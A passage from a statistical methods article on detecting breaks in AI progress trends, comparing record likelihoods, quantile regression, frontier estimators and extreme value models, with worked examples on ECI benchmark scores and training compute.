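The first product covers the records and the second covers all other releases. The trend's height at time t is μ(t), x_i is the score of a new record, and r_i is the standing record that a release failed to beat. The density of the scatter, f, gives the relative probability of each deviation from the trend, and F gives the probability of a deviation below a given value. Each non-record is a censored observation, which means it contributes only the probability of falling below the standing record.

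Failed attempts to beat a record can be quite informative about the trend, even without their scores. Suppose ten releases in a row fall short of the record. If the record is σ above the trend and the scatter is Gumbel, each release has a 69% chance of falling short, and all ten fall short 2.5% of the time. If the trend is lower, so that the record is 3σ above it, all ten fall short 61% of the time. The ten failures therefore favour the lower trend by a factor of 24.

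With Gumbel scatter, the logarithm of the likelihood has a simple form:

ln L = −k·ln σ − Σ_records z_i − Σ_all e^(−z_i)

where k is the number of records and z_i is the distance from the trend to the record standing just after release i, in units of σ. The last sum includes every release, whether or not it has a published score.

To model a kink, the analyst adds the term c·max(0, t − τ) to the trend μ(t), as in the ordinary break search, where τ is the break date and c is the change in slope. The analyst then maximizes the likelihood twice, once with c fixed at zero and once with c and τ free. The difference in maximized ln L measures the evidence for the kink. Because the analyst has still searched for the break date, the usual chi-squared table doesn't apply. The threshold should come from the simulation test, with the likelihood gain in place of the BIC gain.

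A major advantage of fitting the kink this way, rather than drawing lines through the records, is that it accounts for the number of releases. If releases double, the likelihood includes twice as many attempts, so a higher frontier doesn't by itself suggest a steeper trend. The method also allows for the start effect, because the formula gives early releases only the few rivals they actually had. It requires the dates of all serious attempts, but only the records' scores.

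For training compute, the analyst can't assume that a model with an undisclosed figure fell below the standing record, because it might itself be a record. For capability scores, a half-billion-parameter model isn't a serious attempt at the record, but the formula counts it as one unless the analyst leaves it out. When every serious attempt has a score, a likelihood that uses all of the scores will usually be more precise than the record likelihood. The record likelihood is still useful as a check because it depends less on how far the weaker systems fell short.

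*When might we see a marathon world record of less than two* (2014), published in the statistics magazine Significance, applied Smith's model to the fastest men's marathon of each year from 1988 to 2014. Ten of the 27 times were world records. The model had three unknowns, two for a straight trend and one for the spread of Gumbel scatter. Its trend followed the records closely, while an ordinary line through the yearly bests gave slower times than the records. The analysis forecast that the yearly best would probably drop below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and the world record perhaps a few years earlier.

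In their talk *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go*, Mabe and Smith (2026) analysed the fastest women in each Chicago Marathon from 1998, usually the top ten, to judge whether Chepngetich's winning time of under 130 minutes in 2024 was too good to be true. Using only earlier races, they estimated the chance of such a time at 1.1% with a straight trend and 25% with a kink in 2016, just before Nike introduced its Vaporfly shoes.

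They found strong evidence for a kink, but not necessarily in 2016. Moving the kink to 2013 reduced the 25% to 7%, and moving it to 2010 reduced the figure to 6%. An outside event can justify fixing the date in advance, which avoids the search problem. Here, though, the times had already suggested a change in the mid-2010s, so the date was not entirely independent of the data.

The product formula also requires independent attempts. If attempts influence each other, the likelihood can involve integrals over many missing scores at once. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* gives close approximations for these integrals.

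Sometimes nobody knows how many attempts there were. *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* avoids the need for a count by modelling the records directly. One part of its model gives the chance that a record falls in a given period, and the other gives the size of the improvement when it does. Both can change over time, so an analyst could add a trend break to either. The model measures each improvement from the standing record, which accounts for the dependence between successive records. But without a count of attempts, an analyst can't distinguish faster progress from more frequent attempts.

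## Fitting a high quantile of all systems

An analyst with a score for every system can follow the top of the field without using records. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of the scores fall below. Quantile regression extends this to scores that change over time by fitting a line with a chosen share of the systems below it. A 90% line describes strong systems rather than the single best one, and an analyst can look for a break in it much as they would in an ordinary trend line.

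### How the fit works

Ordinary regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared distances. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, replaced the squares with an asymmetric loss. For a quantile τ, each unit of distance adds τ to the loss if the system is above the line and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.9, a system 10 points above the line adds 9 and one 10 points below adds 1, so the fitted line lies above most systems.

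To see how this picks out a quantile, suppose the scores are 120, 135, 140 and 150, with no trend, and τ is 0.7.

| Height of the line | Cost of scores above | Cost of scores below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 45.5 | 0 | 45.5 |
| 135 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| 140 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| 150 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

The height with the lowest total penalty is 140. Half of the scores lie below it and three-quarters lie at or below it, which is as close to 70% as possible with four scores.

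The same reasoning works for any number of systems. If A systems lie above the line and B lie below, raising the line by one unit subtracts τA from the total loss and adds (1 − τ)B. Raising the line therefore reduces the loss as long as τA is greater than (1 − τ)B. The two are equal when B/(A + B) = τ, meaning a share τ of the systems lies below the line.

For a sloping line, the analyst writes each distance as two non-negative numbers, u for the height above the line and v for the depth below it, and solves

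minimise Σ (τ·u_i + (1 − τ)·v_i), subject to a + b·t_i + u_i − v_i = score_i

The unknowns are the intercept a, the slope b and all the u's and v's. The problem only adds these unknowns together and multiplies them by constants, so it is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software solves exactly. At least one best line passes through two or more of the points. With 149 systems released on different dates there are 11,026 pairs, so a computer could find such a line by trying every pair.

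### What it gains over records

If the top score in the example had been 180 instead of 150, the record would be 30 points higher and the 70% quantile would still be 140. The line's best position depends mostly on how many systems are above and below it, even though the loss depends on how far each system is from the line.

A single suspect score can raise the record a lot, but among hundreds of models it hardly moves a high quantile. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, with a name that begins "Benchmaxx". It scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, it scored 48%, against 8% for the runner-up. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out that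 an isolated spike can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked answers, though they didn't investigate this case.

More releases from the same population don't raise the line either. With the Gumbel scatter of the earlier examples (σ = 5, a trend of 10 points a year), the 90% line is 8.4 points above the average system whether developers release 60 systems a year or 600, while the record rises 3.5 points each time the release rate doubles. A quantile line also has no start effect, because its height doesn't depend on how many systems came before. The 90% line of new releases bends as soon as the trend does, whereas the record line bent about eight months late in the earlier example of a slowdown from 10 to 5 points a year.

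The trend in a high quantile is harder to estimate precisely than the average trend. If the scatter is normally distributed, the slope of a 90% line has a standard error about 1.7 times that of an average trend, so estimating it equally precisely takes nearly three times as many systems. For a 95% line, the standard error is 2.1 times that of an average trend.

The larger standard error can be worth accepting when a change affects only the leaders. In the earlier example where only the leading tenth of systems sped up, by 10 points a year, the average trend changed by 1 point a year, with a standard error of about 3. If the leaders' systems are consistently the best, the 95% line runs through the middle of that group and changes by the full 10 points a year, with a standard error of very roughly 6. The change is then more than one and a half times its standard error, up from a third, but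 still too small to detect reliably.

A high quantile still depends on the spread of scores. Because the spread of the ECI scores narrowed, the 90% quantile rose about 7.5 points less than the median from 2023 to 2026. If the median was close to the average, the quantile rose roughly 42 points, compared with 49 for the average and 36 for the record.

### Dilution by small systems

The main weakness of a quantile line is that it depends on which systems are in the dataset. Suppose developers release 100 systems a year, so 10 of them lie above the 90% line. The next year they release the same kind of systems plus 100 small ones, all with low scores. The 10 systems above the old line are now only 5% of the 200. The new 90% line must have 20 systems above it, so it drops to where the 80% line was.

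With the Gumbel scatter used above, that is a drop of 3.8 points, or four and a half months of progress, even though no system got worse. If the small systems arrive gradually over the year, the 90% line rises by about 6 points that year instead of 10, and a break search could easily report a slowdown.

A top-N rule has the opposite problem. The table shows the eventual change in height, relative to the trend, when releases rise from 100 to 200 a year.

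| Measure | 100 more systems like the old ones | 100 small systems |
|---|---|---|
| Record | +3.5 points | 0 |
| Tenth-best release of the year | +3.6 points | 0 |
| 90% line | 0 | −3.8 points |

So neither a fixed number nor a fixed share of systems is safe in general. The choice depends on what kind of systems are being added, which an analyst can often tell from the sizes and prices of the new releases.

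Dilution gets worse as small systems multiply. If there are r small systems for every serious one, and all of them score below the line, then a line at quantile τ of the whole dataset sits at quantile

1 − (1 − τ)(1 + r)

of the serious systems. With r = 4 and τ = 0.9, this is 50%. An analyst who believed the line followed the top tenth would really be following the median serious system.

The ECI data probably contain the reverse effect, because very weak models almost disappeared from them after 2024. Suppose a quarter of the 2024 systems were tiny models of a kind that Epoch AI then stopped including. The 90% line of the whole dataset would have been about the 87% line of the other systems. Dropping the tiny models would raise the 90% line by about 1.7 points if the other systems' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The average would rise by about 6 points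 if the tiny models scored 25 points below the others. A high quantile is therefore less sensitive to this kind of change than an average, but a false rise of 1.7 points in one year is still enough to affect a claim about acceleration.

### Keeping the population comparable

One response is to give the systems different weights, which multiply their losses. If each model family has a total weight of one, the six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder that Alibaba released in one week count as a single system. Weights can also hold the mix of systems constant. Suppose 20 of 100 systems were small in the first year and 120 of 200 in the second. Giving each small system in the second year a weight of 1/6 keeps small systems at 20% of the total weight. The fit is still a linear program. Choosing the weights takes judgement, so an analyst should do it before looking for a break.

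Another response is to fit the line only to a group whose meaning stays the same, such as flagship models. This is simpler and easier to explain, but the group's boundary can be hard to define. A fixed minimum size becomes easier to meet every year as models grow. Setting the minimum as a share of the largest model so far avoids that problem, but makes inclusion depend on a record again.

An analyst can also fit the quantile as a function of both date and log training compute. Small systems then mostly affect the fitted quantile for small systems. But the slope over time now measures progress at a given amount of compute, so it leaves out the gains from larger training runs, which may be a large part of what the analyst wanted to measure. The regression would also exclude many leading models, because their developers don't publish training compute.

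Fitting several quantiles side by side is helpful for any population. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) fits lines at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% for the core counts, clock frequency and cache size of computer processors. From around 2000, the trends in these quantities became less obvious and the variation grew, so a single line would have described the hardware poorly.

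For AI scores, comparing the quantile lines can help distinguish the possible causes of a bend. If the 75% and 90% lines drop while the record and the tenth-best release stay on trend, dilution is the likely cause. A change among the leaders should bend the 95% line but not the median. If all the lines bend at the same time and by similar amounts, a change in the whole field is more plausible, although a change in how Epoch AI scores models could produce the same pattern.

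### Testing and dating a break

Qu (2008), in *Testing for structural change in regression quantiles*, proposed tests for a break at an unknown date. One of them fits a single quantile line to the whole period. The analyst then goes through the systems in order of release and keeps a running total, adding τ for each system above the line and subtracting 1 − τ for each one below. For a 90% line, that means adding 0.9 or subtracting 0.1. If the quantile is stable, about one system in ten lies above the line throughout, and the total stays near zero. A long stretch with too many or too few systems above the line makes the total drift away from zero.

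The test statistic is the largest distance of the total from zero, divided by √(n·τ(1 − τ)). For a series with no trend, it follows the same Kolmogorov distribution as Castillo-Mateo's test for records, so a value of 1.36 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose there are 149 systems, and 4 of the first 75 and 11 of the other 74 are above the 90% line. The total after the first 75 is 4 × 0.9 − 71 × 0.1 = −3.5, and dividing its distance from zero by 3.66 gives a statistic of about 0.96. This is well below 1.36, so the test doesn't detect a change even though nearly three times as many systems are above the line in the second half.

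Qu also gives a version that tests for a change anywhere in a range of quantiles, and another type of test that compares lines fitted to different parts of the sample. The running-total tests have a practical advantage at high quantiles because they don't require estimating how densely the systems are packed near the line.

*Estimating Structural Changes in Regression Quantiles* (Oka and Qu, 2010) dates a break by fitting separate quantile lines before and after each candidate date and choosing the date with the smallest total asymmetric loss. The method can handle several breaks. Adding the losses from several quantiles gives a more precise date if those quantiles break at the same time. Oka and Qu suggest using quantiles 5 to 15 percentage points apart and reporting the result for each quantile alongside the joint result.

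Oka and Qu's examples show why the choice of quantile matters. US economic growth became less volatile from the early to mid-1980s. They found that the change mainly affected the upper quantiles of quarterly growth, so expansions were slower but recessions were as severe as before. They also found two breaks in the blood alcohol levels of young California drivers from 1983 to 2007, close to a 1984 law on the minimum drinking age and a 1991 rise in beer tax. The changes were smaller at the higher quantiles, which suggests that the policies affected heavy drinkers less.

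Oka and Qu's theory excludes explanatory variables that trend over time, which they note need separate treatment. In a chart of AI progress, the explanatory variable is time itself, so their theory doesn't apply directly. The standard thresholds for the running-total test don't apply either, because the trend line is partly fitted to the drift that the test measures. The simulation test described for records solves both problems, provided the analyst runs the quantile search on each simulated dataset instead of the record search.

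Fitting separate lines before and after a break allows a jump between them. If the two lines should meet, the analyst can use the bent-line method that Li, Wei, Chappell and He published in 2011. It fits the same joined lines as the usual break search, but minimizes the asymmetric loss instead of squared distances. Li and colleagues also discussed three ways to test whether a bend exists. *Estimation and Inference for Multi-Kink Quantile Regression* (2020) extends the model to several bends.

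Li and colleagues applied it to the running speed of land mammals. On logarithmic scales, maximum speed rises with body mass up to a point and then falls. A dataset of this kind, described in R Documentation's *Mammals*, comes with a widely used software package for quantile regression. The dataset flags species for which speed is not an important part of life, including the sloth, the porcupine and the hippopotamus. These species resemble small AI models built for low cost, and exactly how slow they are has little effect on a high quantile.

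Each speed in that dataset is the fastest sprint on record for that species. Species timed more often may therefore have higher values, and quantile regression across species can't remove this bias. The same applies to AI scores if developers run a benchmark several times and publish only the best result.

### How many systems a high quantile needs

A 90th-percentile line fitted to 149 systems leaves about 15 above it, a 95th-percentile line leaves 7, and a 98th-percentile line leaves 3. The line's position and slope depend heavily on these few systems, so the errors in estimating them can be lopsided and much larger than standard formulas give. Conventional large-sample theory fails far enough into the tails, so *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) develops a theory for this situation.

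*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) gives a rule of thumb for when ordinary standard errors are reasonable. For a high quantile, at least 30 systems should lie above the line for each coefficient in the model, or perhaps 15 to 20 when the explanatory variables are continuous, as dates are. The table applies the rule to a bent line with a known bend date, which has three coefficients.

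| Quantile | 149 systems (ECI, December 2025) | 230 systems (ECI, September 2026) | 428 notable models with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.4 | 19.2 | 35.7 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 15.3 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

By the looser standard, the September ECI data support ordinary standard errors up to about the 80% line, and the compute data almost up to the 90% line. Searching for the bend date makes the requirement stricter. So does a bend near the end of the series, because only the systems after the bend can show the new slope. The last tenth of the ECI series, for example, is 23 of the 230 systems, and only two or three of those would lie above a 90% line.

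Ignoring the rule tends to make results look too certain. Chernozhukov and colleagues modelled Citigroup's daily share returns over 1,738 days with seven coefficients. In the middle of the distribution, ordinary intervals closely matched intervals designed for extreme quantiles. In the tails, especially beyond the most extreme 5%, the ordinary intervals were often too narrow. At the 5% quantile, the data contain about 12 tail observations per coefficient, just under the looser threshold.

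The ordinary bootstrap fails for extreme quantiles, as it does for maxima. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2009), in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, provided practical alternatives. One draws subsamples much smaller than the dataset and fits a less extreme quantile to each, so that the number of tail observations stays about the same. For the Citigroup data, each subsample had 91 days. The later overview recommends computing both ordinary and extreme-quantile intervals in most cases, and treating a large difference between them as a warning.

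These methods assume that extreme values don't cluster in time. AI releases may well violate this assumption, because a developer with a very strong new model often releases several versions of it at once. If five of the 15 systems above a line are versions of the same model, the line has less support than 15 independent systems would give it. Keeping one version per family is a crude but sensible precaution.

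### Quantiles of AI benchmark scores

None of the break analyses of training compute or ECI scores described above used quantile regression, and published searches for a quantile break in either dataset are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues did apply quantile regression to AI benchmarks, fitting 98% curves to the scores of about 7,000 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on six benchmarks. They plotted scores against the compute used to train the underlying base model, so the curves show what developers could achieve with a given amount of that compute after further training. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reached 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

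They preferred a quantile to the maximum partly because the number of models at each compute level varied widely and changed over time. A maximum would have reflected the number of attempts as well as real improvement. With thousands of models in the data, well over a hundred in total were above even a 98% curve, though many were variants of the same few base models. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, 197 of the models were built on Llama 3 8B and 185 on Qwen2.5 14B.

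To test whether the curves were stable, Zhang and colleagues divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and counted how many models from the following period exceeded it. If nothing had changed, 2% of those models should have exceeded the curve. For four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that, which is a wide margin because it allows any share from 0% to 4%. On the hardest MATH problems, clearly more models than expected exceeded the earliest curve, so the score attainable with a given amount of compute had risen.

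A second model included system size, a smooth time trend and a shift at a fixed date. For an AI system with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98% quantile on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These increases are evidence of rapid progress but not of a break, because they combine the smooth trend with the shift, and the shift's date was chosen in advance rather than estimated from the data.

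Counting the new systems above an old line is also a simple way to check capability scores for a break. An analyst could fit a 90th-percentile line to the ECI scores up to the end of 2025, extend it, and count how many of the 58 systems released by mid-August 2026 lie above it. If the trend held steady, about 6 would. If the line were exactly right, there would be 11 or more only about 3% of the time. Because the extended line has its own error, the count needed to signal a break would be higher, and the analyst could estimate it by simulation.

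## Fitting an upper envelope or the distribution of the best

A high quantile follows strong systems, but some questions are about the very best ones. One way to study those is to draw the upper edge of the whole cloud of scores, treating it as the limit of what developers could achieve at each date. Another is to take the best score of each quarter or year and model how those scores are distributed, which allows for luck. Economists have done most of the work on edges, and hydrologists and climate scientists much of the work on distributions. (The "envelope models" of multivariate statistics are an unrelated method for simplifying data with many variables.)

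### The lowest line above every system

Envelope regression looks for the lowest line with no system above it. Jirak, Meister and Reiss (2013), in *Adaptive function estimation in nonparametric regression with one-sided errors*, define "lowest" by adding up the height of the curve at every data point. For a straight line, the analyst solves

minimise Σ (a + b·t_i), subject to a + b·t_i ≥ score_i for every system i

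This is a linear program, like the quantile fit. Because the scores are fixed, minimising the total height also minimises the total gap between the line and the systems below it.

In the ten-release example, the line runs through the scores of 12 in year 4 and 19 in year 9, so its slope is 1.4 points a year. Adding the second developer's five systems makes it run through 12 in year 4 and 21 in year 8, which raises the slope to 2.25. The true trend is 2 in both cases. The slope rises by 0.85, compared with 0.40 for the line through the records and 0.13 for the line through all scores.

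Only two of the 15 points determine the line. Any of the other 13 scores could be lower by any amount without changing it. But if the system that scored 21 had scored 19, the slope would be 1.83. In *Linear programming problems for frontier estimation*, Bouchard, Girard and colleagues (2011) found that a small number of points usually determine the whole edge for more flexible curves too.

The definition of "lowest" can also matter. The *npbr* software package for fitting edges, by Daouia, Laurent and Noh, minimises the area under the curve instead of the curve's total height at the data points. Both methods give a slope of 2.25 for the fifteen releases. If developers then released 13 weak systems in year 10, the total-height method would give more weight to late dates. Its line would then pass through the scores of 21 and 23, and the slope would drop to 1. The area method's line would not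 change, so that method is safer when release rates vary.

### A bend in the envelope

To look for a kink, the analyst can add the usual term c·max(0, t − τ) and solve the program at each candidate date. Daouia and colleagues give a version of BIC for envelopes, which they use to choose the degree of a polynomial:

BIC = ln(total gap) + k·ln(n)/(2n)

The linear program uses gaps instead of squared distances on the assumption that shortfalls from the edge follow an exponential distribution, with many systems just below the edge and fewer further down. Jirak and colleagues note that the program gives the maximum-likelihood fit for such shortfalls.

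For the fifteen releases, the best-fitting bend is in year 8, where the slope falls from 2.25 to 1. It reduces the total gap by 11%, from 68.75 to 61.25. Because the bend adds two parameters, it would have to reduce the gap by more than 16.5% to lower the BIC. The straight line therefore has the lower BIC (4.41 against 4.48), and it is the correct model here.

The penalty is much weaker in larger datasets. With 149 systems, a 3.3% cut would be enough, even though only a few systems touch the edge. For 46 yearly best times over 1,500 metres, the criterion selected a polynomial of degree 11. Simulating a steady trend, as described for records, is a better way to judge whether a bend is real.

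The running times also show an advantage of fitting yearly bests rather than records. The best time of the year improved until around 2000 and then got worse. An envelope fitted to yearly bests can show that worsening, while a record series can only go flat.

### When there is no edge

Envelope regression works best when there is a hard limit and many systems come close to it. Suppose the chance that a system lands within a small distance y of the limit is proportional to y^α. Halving the error of a straight envelope then takes about 2^α times as many systems. That is twice as many when α is 1, as with exponential shortfalls, and sixteen times as many when α is 4, where very few systems get near the limit.

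With Gumbel or normal scatter, there is no limit at all, and the envelope keeps rising as developers release more systems. For a Gumbel upper tail and a release rate that starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate g, the yearly number of releases that score above a high level y at date t is roughly

λ₀·e^(−(y − (b + σg)t)/σ)

which is what a constant release rate and a trend of b + σg would produce. The highest points look the same in both cases, so no method of drawing the edge can distinguish faster progress from steady growth in releases.

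Training compute may come close to a hard limit in some periods, but compute estimates are poorly suited to a method that depends on two points. An envelope fitted to Epoch AI's older data would very probably have passed through AlphaGo Zero, whose compute estimate has since been revised to less than a hundredth of its earlier value. Daouia and colleagues recommend envelopes for the toughness of nuclear reactor steel because engineers measure toughness accurately. AI scores and compute estimates are rarely that accurate.

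### Staircases and concave frontiers

Economists developed most edge-fitting methods to compare firms. They plot each firm's output against its inputs, and the edge shows the most that any firm has produced with a given amount of labour or money.

The free disposal hull makes only one assumption, that having more of an input never forces a firm to produce less. Its edge at input x is the highest output of any firm that used x or less:

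edge(x) = max{y_i : x_i ≤ x}

If x is the release date and y the score, the free disposal hull is the running maximum. The frontier series in AI is therefore a special case of an established economic method and has the same weaknesses. Daouia and colleagues warn that the hull underestimates the true edge and is very sensitive to outliers.

The economic version can handle several inputs at once. For example, an analyst could use release date and price to find the best score available by a given date at or below a given price. That would show progress among cheap systems without a separate definition of a small model.

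Data envelopment analysis also assumes that mixtures are possible. If one firm makes 10 units with 2 workers and another makes 20 with 6, a firm with 4 workers should be able to make at least 15. The edge is then the lowest concave curve above the staircase, so its slope can fall but never rise.

This is often reasonable for labour but not for time. In the fifteen-release example, the concave edge runs through scores of 5, 12, 21 and 23, and its slope falls from 2.33 to 2.25 and then to 1, even though the underlying trend is straight. If release date is the input, data envelopment analysis can show a slowdown but never an acceleration, so an analyst shouldn't use it to look for breaks in a score.

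Technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) avoids this problem by leaving the date out of the curve. The analyst fits an edge to all products available at a given time, using their technical characteristics as inputs and outputs. For each product that was on the edge when it was released, the analyst measures how far newer products have moved the edge beyond it. If a processor released in 2020 was on the edge then, and the 2024 edge has twice its output for the same inputs, the yearly growth factor is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The analyst averages these factors to get the rate of progress and uses it to project the edge forward.

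TFDEA is useful for products with several important characteristics, but it makes a sudden change in growth look gradual because each product's rate is an average over the whole time from its release to the date of the analysis. If growth rises from 10% to 20% a year halfway through an eight-year period, a product released at the start shows growth of about 15%, and one released two years later about 17%. The method also uses only products that were on the edge at release, so selection affects it much as it affects a record series.

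### Separating noise from distance to the edge

An envelope treats every score as exact. Stochastic frontier models, which two groups of economists introduced in 1977, allow some systems to be above the edge by mistake:

score_i = a + b·t_i + v_i − u_i

Here v_i is noise, which can be positive or negative, and u_i is the system's true shortfall from the edge, which can't be negative. A lucky benchmark result raises v_i, so it doesn't have to raise the edge.

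The analyst sees only the difference between v_i and u_i and needs assumptions to separate them. A common choice is normal noise with half-normal or exponential shortfalls. Under these assumptions, noise is symmetric, so any long tail of low scores comes from shortfalls. Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, note that the separation depends on such assumptions.

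Without them, we can learn little about the edge from the data. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) cites a proof that, with normal noise, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 100 systems to 10,000 only doubles that logarithm, but it cuts the standard error of an average to a tenth.

The usual assumptions don't fit AI scores well. If the long tail is on the upper side, as with Gumbel scatter, the estimated shortfalls are zero and the frontier coincides with the ordinary trend line. If the long tail is on the lower side, as in the early ECI data, much of it comes from tiny models that nobody built to set records. The statistical model would treat their low scores as failures to reach the frontier.

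A search for breaks also depends on how the shortfalls change over time. If their distribution is constant, the edge runs parallel to the average, so any break appears in both. Detecting a change that occurs only among the leaders requires a model in which the typical shortfall can grow or shrink. Such a model has more quantities to estimate, and a change in which small systems Epoch AI includes could look like a change in the shortfalls.

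Analysts can often estimate the measurement error in benchmark scores separately, which is an advantage over company accounts. Epoch AI publishes an interval for each ECI score. Analysts could use those intervals to set the size of v_i, and would then have less to infer from the shape of the scatter.

### The best of a fixed number of draws

Cazals and colleagues proposed the order-m frontier, which is the expected best of m systems drawn at random. Since m is fixed, the frontier doesn't rise merely because developers release more systems of the same kind.

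No random drawing is necessary. If a period has n scores, sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is

Σ score_(j) · [(j/n)^m − ((j − 1)/n)^m]

where score_(j) is the jth lowest. The bracket is the chance that the best of m draws, with replacement, is that score. For scores of 120, 135, 140 and 150 and an m of 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the order-2 frontier is 142.2. If the top score were 180, the record would be 30 points higher and the order-2 frontier 13.1 points higher.

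The top score has much less weight in larger samples. With 60 systems and an m of 10, its weight is 15%, so a 10-point error in the top score moves the frontier by 1.5 points. *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* argues that although producers hope for exceptional results, a few extreme ones shouldn't determine the frontier unless the analyst knows that the measurements are accurate.

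Cazals and colleagues applied the method to about 10,000 French post offices, using the lowest cost instead of the highest output. The share of offices with costs below the frontier was 27% at m = 30 and roughly 10% at m = 50, and it changed little at higher values of m. As m grows without limit, the order-m frontier approaches the free disposal hull.

With the Gumbel scatter of the earlier examples (σ = 5), the order-10 frontier is σ·ln 10, or 11.5 points, above the average system, whether developers release 60 systems a year or 600. About 5% of systems score higher, so it is close to a 95% quantile line. If the release rate grows, the record's slope is b + σg and the order-10 frontier's is b. The difference estimates how much of the record's rise comes from more attempts. The order-m frontier leaves those gains out, so it complements the record series but doesn't replace it.

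The choice of which systems to draw from can bias the estimated slope. In the standard definition, the draws come from all firms that used no more than a given input. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) describes a related method, order-α, which takes a quantile of the same group. If the input is the release date, that group is every system released by that date, however old. Once the trend's total rise is large compared with the scatter, the best of m draws is usually the newest, and the newest of m random dates falls on average m/(m + 1) of the way through the history. With an m of 10, a true slope of 10 points a year would be estimated as about 9.1.

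The remedy is to draw only from systems of about the same date. The analyst can group systems by quarter or use an extension by Cazals and colleagues that gives observations less weight the farther they are from the value of interest. This weighting makes neighbouring values of the frontier depend on each other, so separate quarters are easier to test for a break.

For a fixed m, the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, like the error of an average. The ordinary bootstrap therefore works in large samples, although it does not work for a maximum. But adding small systems lowers the order-m frontier, just as it lowers a quantile. If developers release as many small systems as serious ones, half of the ten draws are small systems on average, and the order-10 frontier drops by about 3.8 points.

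### The best of each period

The other approach starts with the best score among the systems released in each period. Unlike the running maximum, this series can fall. If systems from different periods are independent, their best scores are too, which removes the main obstacle to using ordinary statistical methods.

For large periods, theory suggests a distribution for the best score. Kojadinovic and Naveau (2015), in *Detecting distributional changes in samples of independent block maxima*, write this generalised extreme value distribution as

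G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ·(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets its position, the scale σ its width and the shape ξ its upper tail. If ξ is zero, it is the Gumbel distribution. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a hard upper limit at μ + σ/|ξ|. (Some authors reverse the sign of ξ.)

To study progress, the analyst lets the location change over time. With Gumbel scatter, a trend with a kink looks like this:

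μ_t = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + σ·ln n_t

The last term accounts for the number of releases n_t in the period, because the best of n Gumbel draws is σ·ln n higher on average than a single draw. The other terms then describe how a typical serious attempt has improved.

Among the fifteen releases, the best scores of the ten years are 5, 2, 6, 12, 7, 11, 16, 21, 19 and 23, and an ordinary line through them rises by 2.25 points a year. From year 6 there are two releases a year, which gives those years' best scores an advantage of σ·ln 2. Estimated from the scatter of all fifteen scores, σ is about 2.4, so the advantage is 1.6 points. Correcting for this by subtracting 1.6 from each of the last five best scores lowers the slope to 2.01. The true slope is 2, though such a close match is partly luck.

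If ξ isn't zero, the term σ·ln n becomes σ·(n^ξ − 1)/ξ, and the scale is multiplied by n^ξ. With a σ of 5 and a ξ of −0.2, increasing the number of releases from 60 to 120 raises the location by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 points for Gumbel scatter (ξ = 0). An analysis should therefore report results for more than one plausible value of ξ.

Releases that copy each other add less than independent ones, so the effect of ln n_t may be smaller than σ. But if the number of releases grows at a constant percentage rate, ln n_t is a straight line in time, and a regression can't separate its effect from the trend, just as the envelope couldn't. The analyst then has to estimate σ from the scatter or rely on periods when the release rate changed abruptly.

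The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, once with c fixed at zero and once with c and τ free. The threshold for the difference in log-likelihood should come from data simulated without a kink, as with the record likelihood.

### Using more than the maximum

The ECI data of September 2026 cover 230 systems over 15 quarters, about 15 per quarter. Keeping only the best score from each quarter discards much of that information. *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach* (2016) quotes Richard L. Smith, who asked in 1986 how to improve on yearly maxima when the ten largest values of each year are available. The solution is to fit a joint distribution to the r best scores, which has the same location, scale and shape parameters as the distribution of the maximum.

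For Gumbel scatter, the log-likelihood of one period is

ln L = −r·ln σ − (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_r) − e^(−z_r)

where z_j is the distance of the jth-best score from the location, in units of σ. If σ is known, the value of μ that maximises this is the rth-best score plus σ·ln r. The higher scores make no difference, so one inflated score at the top has almost no effect on the estimated location. It can still affect the estimate of σ.

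Using more of each quarter's top scores makes the trend estimate more precise. With a σ of 5 and a known break date halfway through 15 quarters, the standard error of the change in slope is nearly 5 points a year if only the best score from each quarter is used. Using the five best reduces it to about 2. An acceleration of 7 points a year would then be more than three times its standard error, up from one and a half times. This calculation assumes the systems are independent, so the gain is smaller if, for example, three of a quarter's five best scores belong to versions of one model.

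The gaps between the best scores also give an estimate of σ. With Gumbel scatter, the gap between the best and second-best scores averages σ, the next gap σ/2, the next σ/3 and so on. Multiplying each gap by its rank and averaging the results estimates the scatter near the top, which is the part that affects records. The spread of the whole dataset can greatly overstate this scatter.

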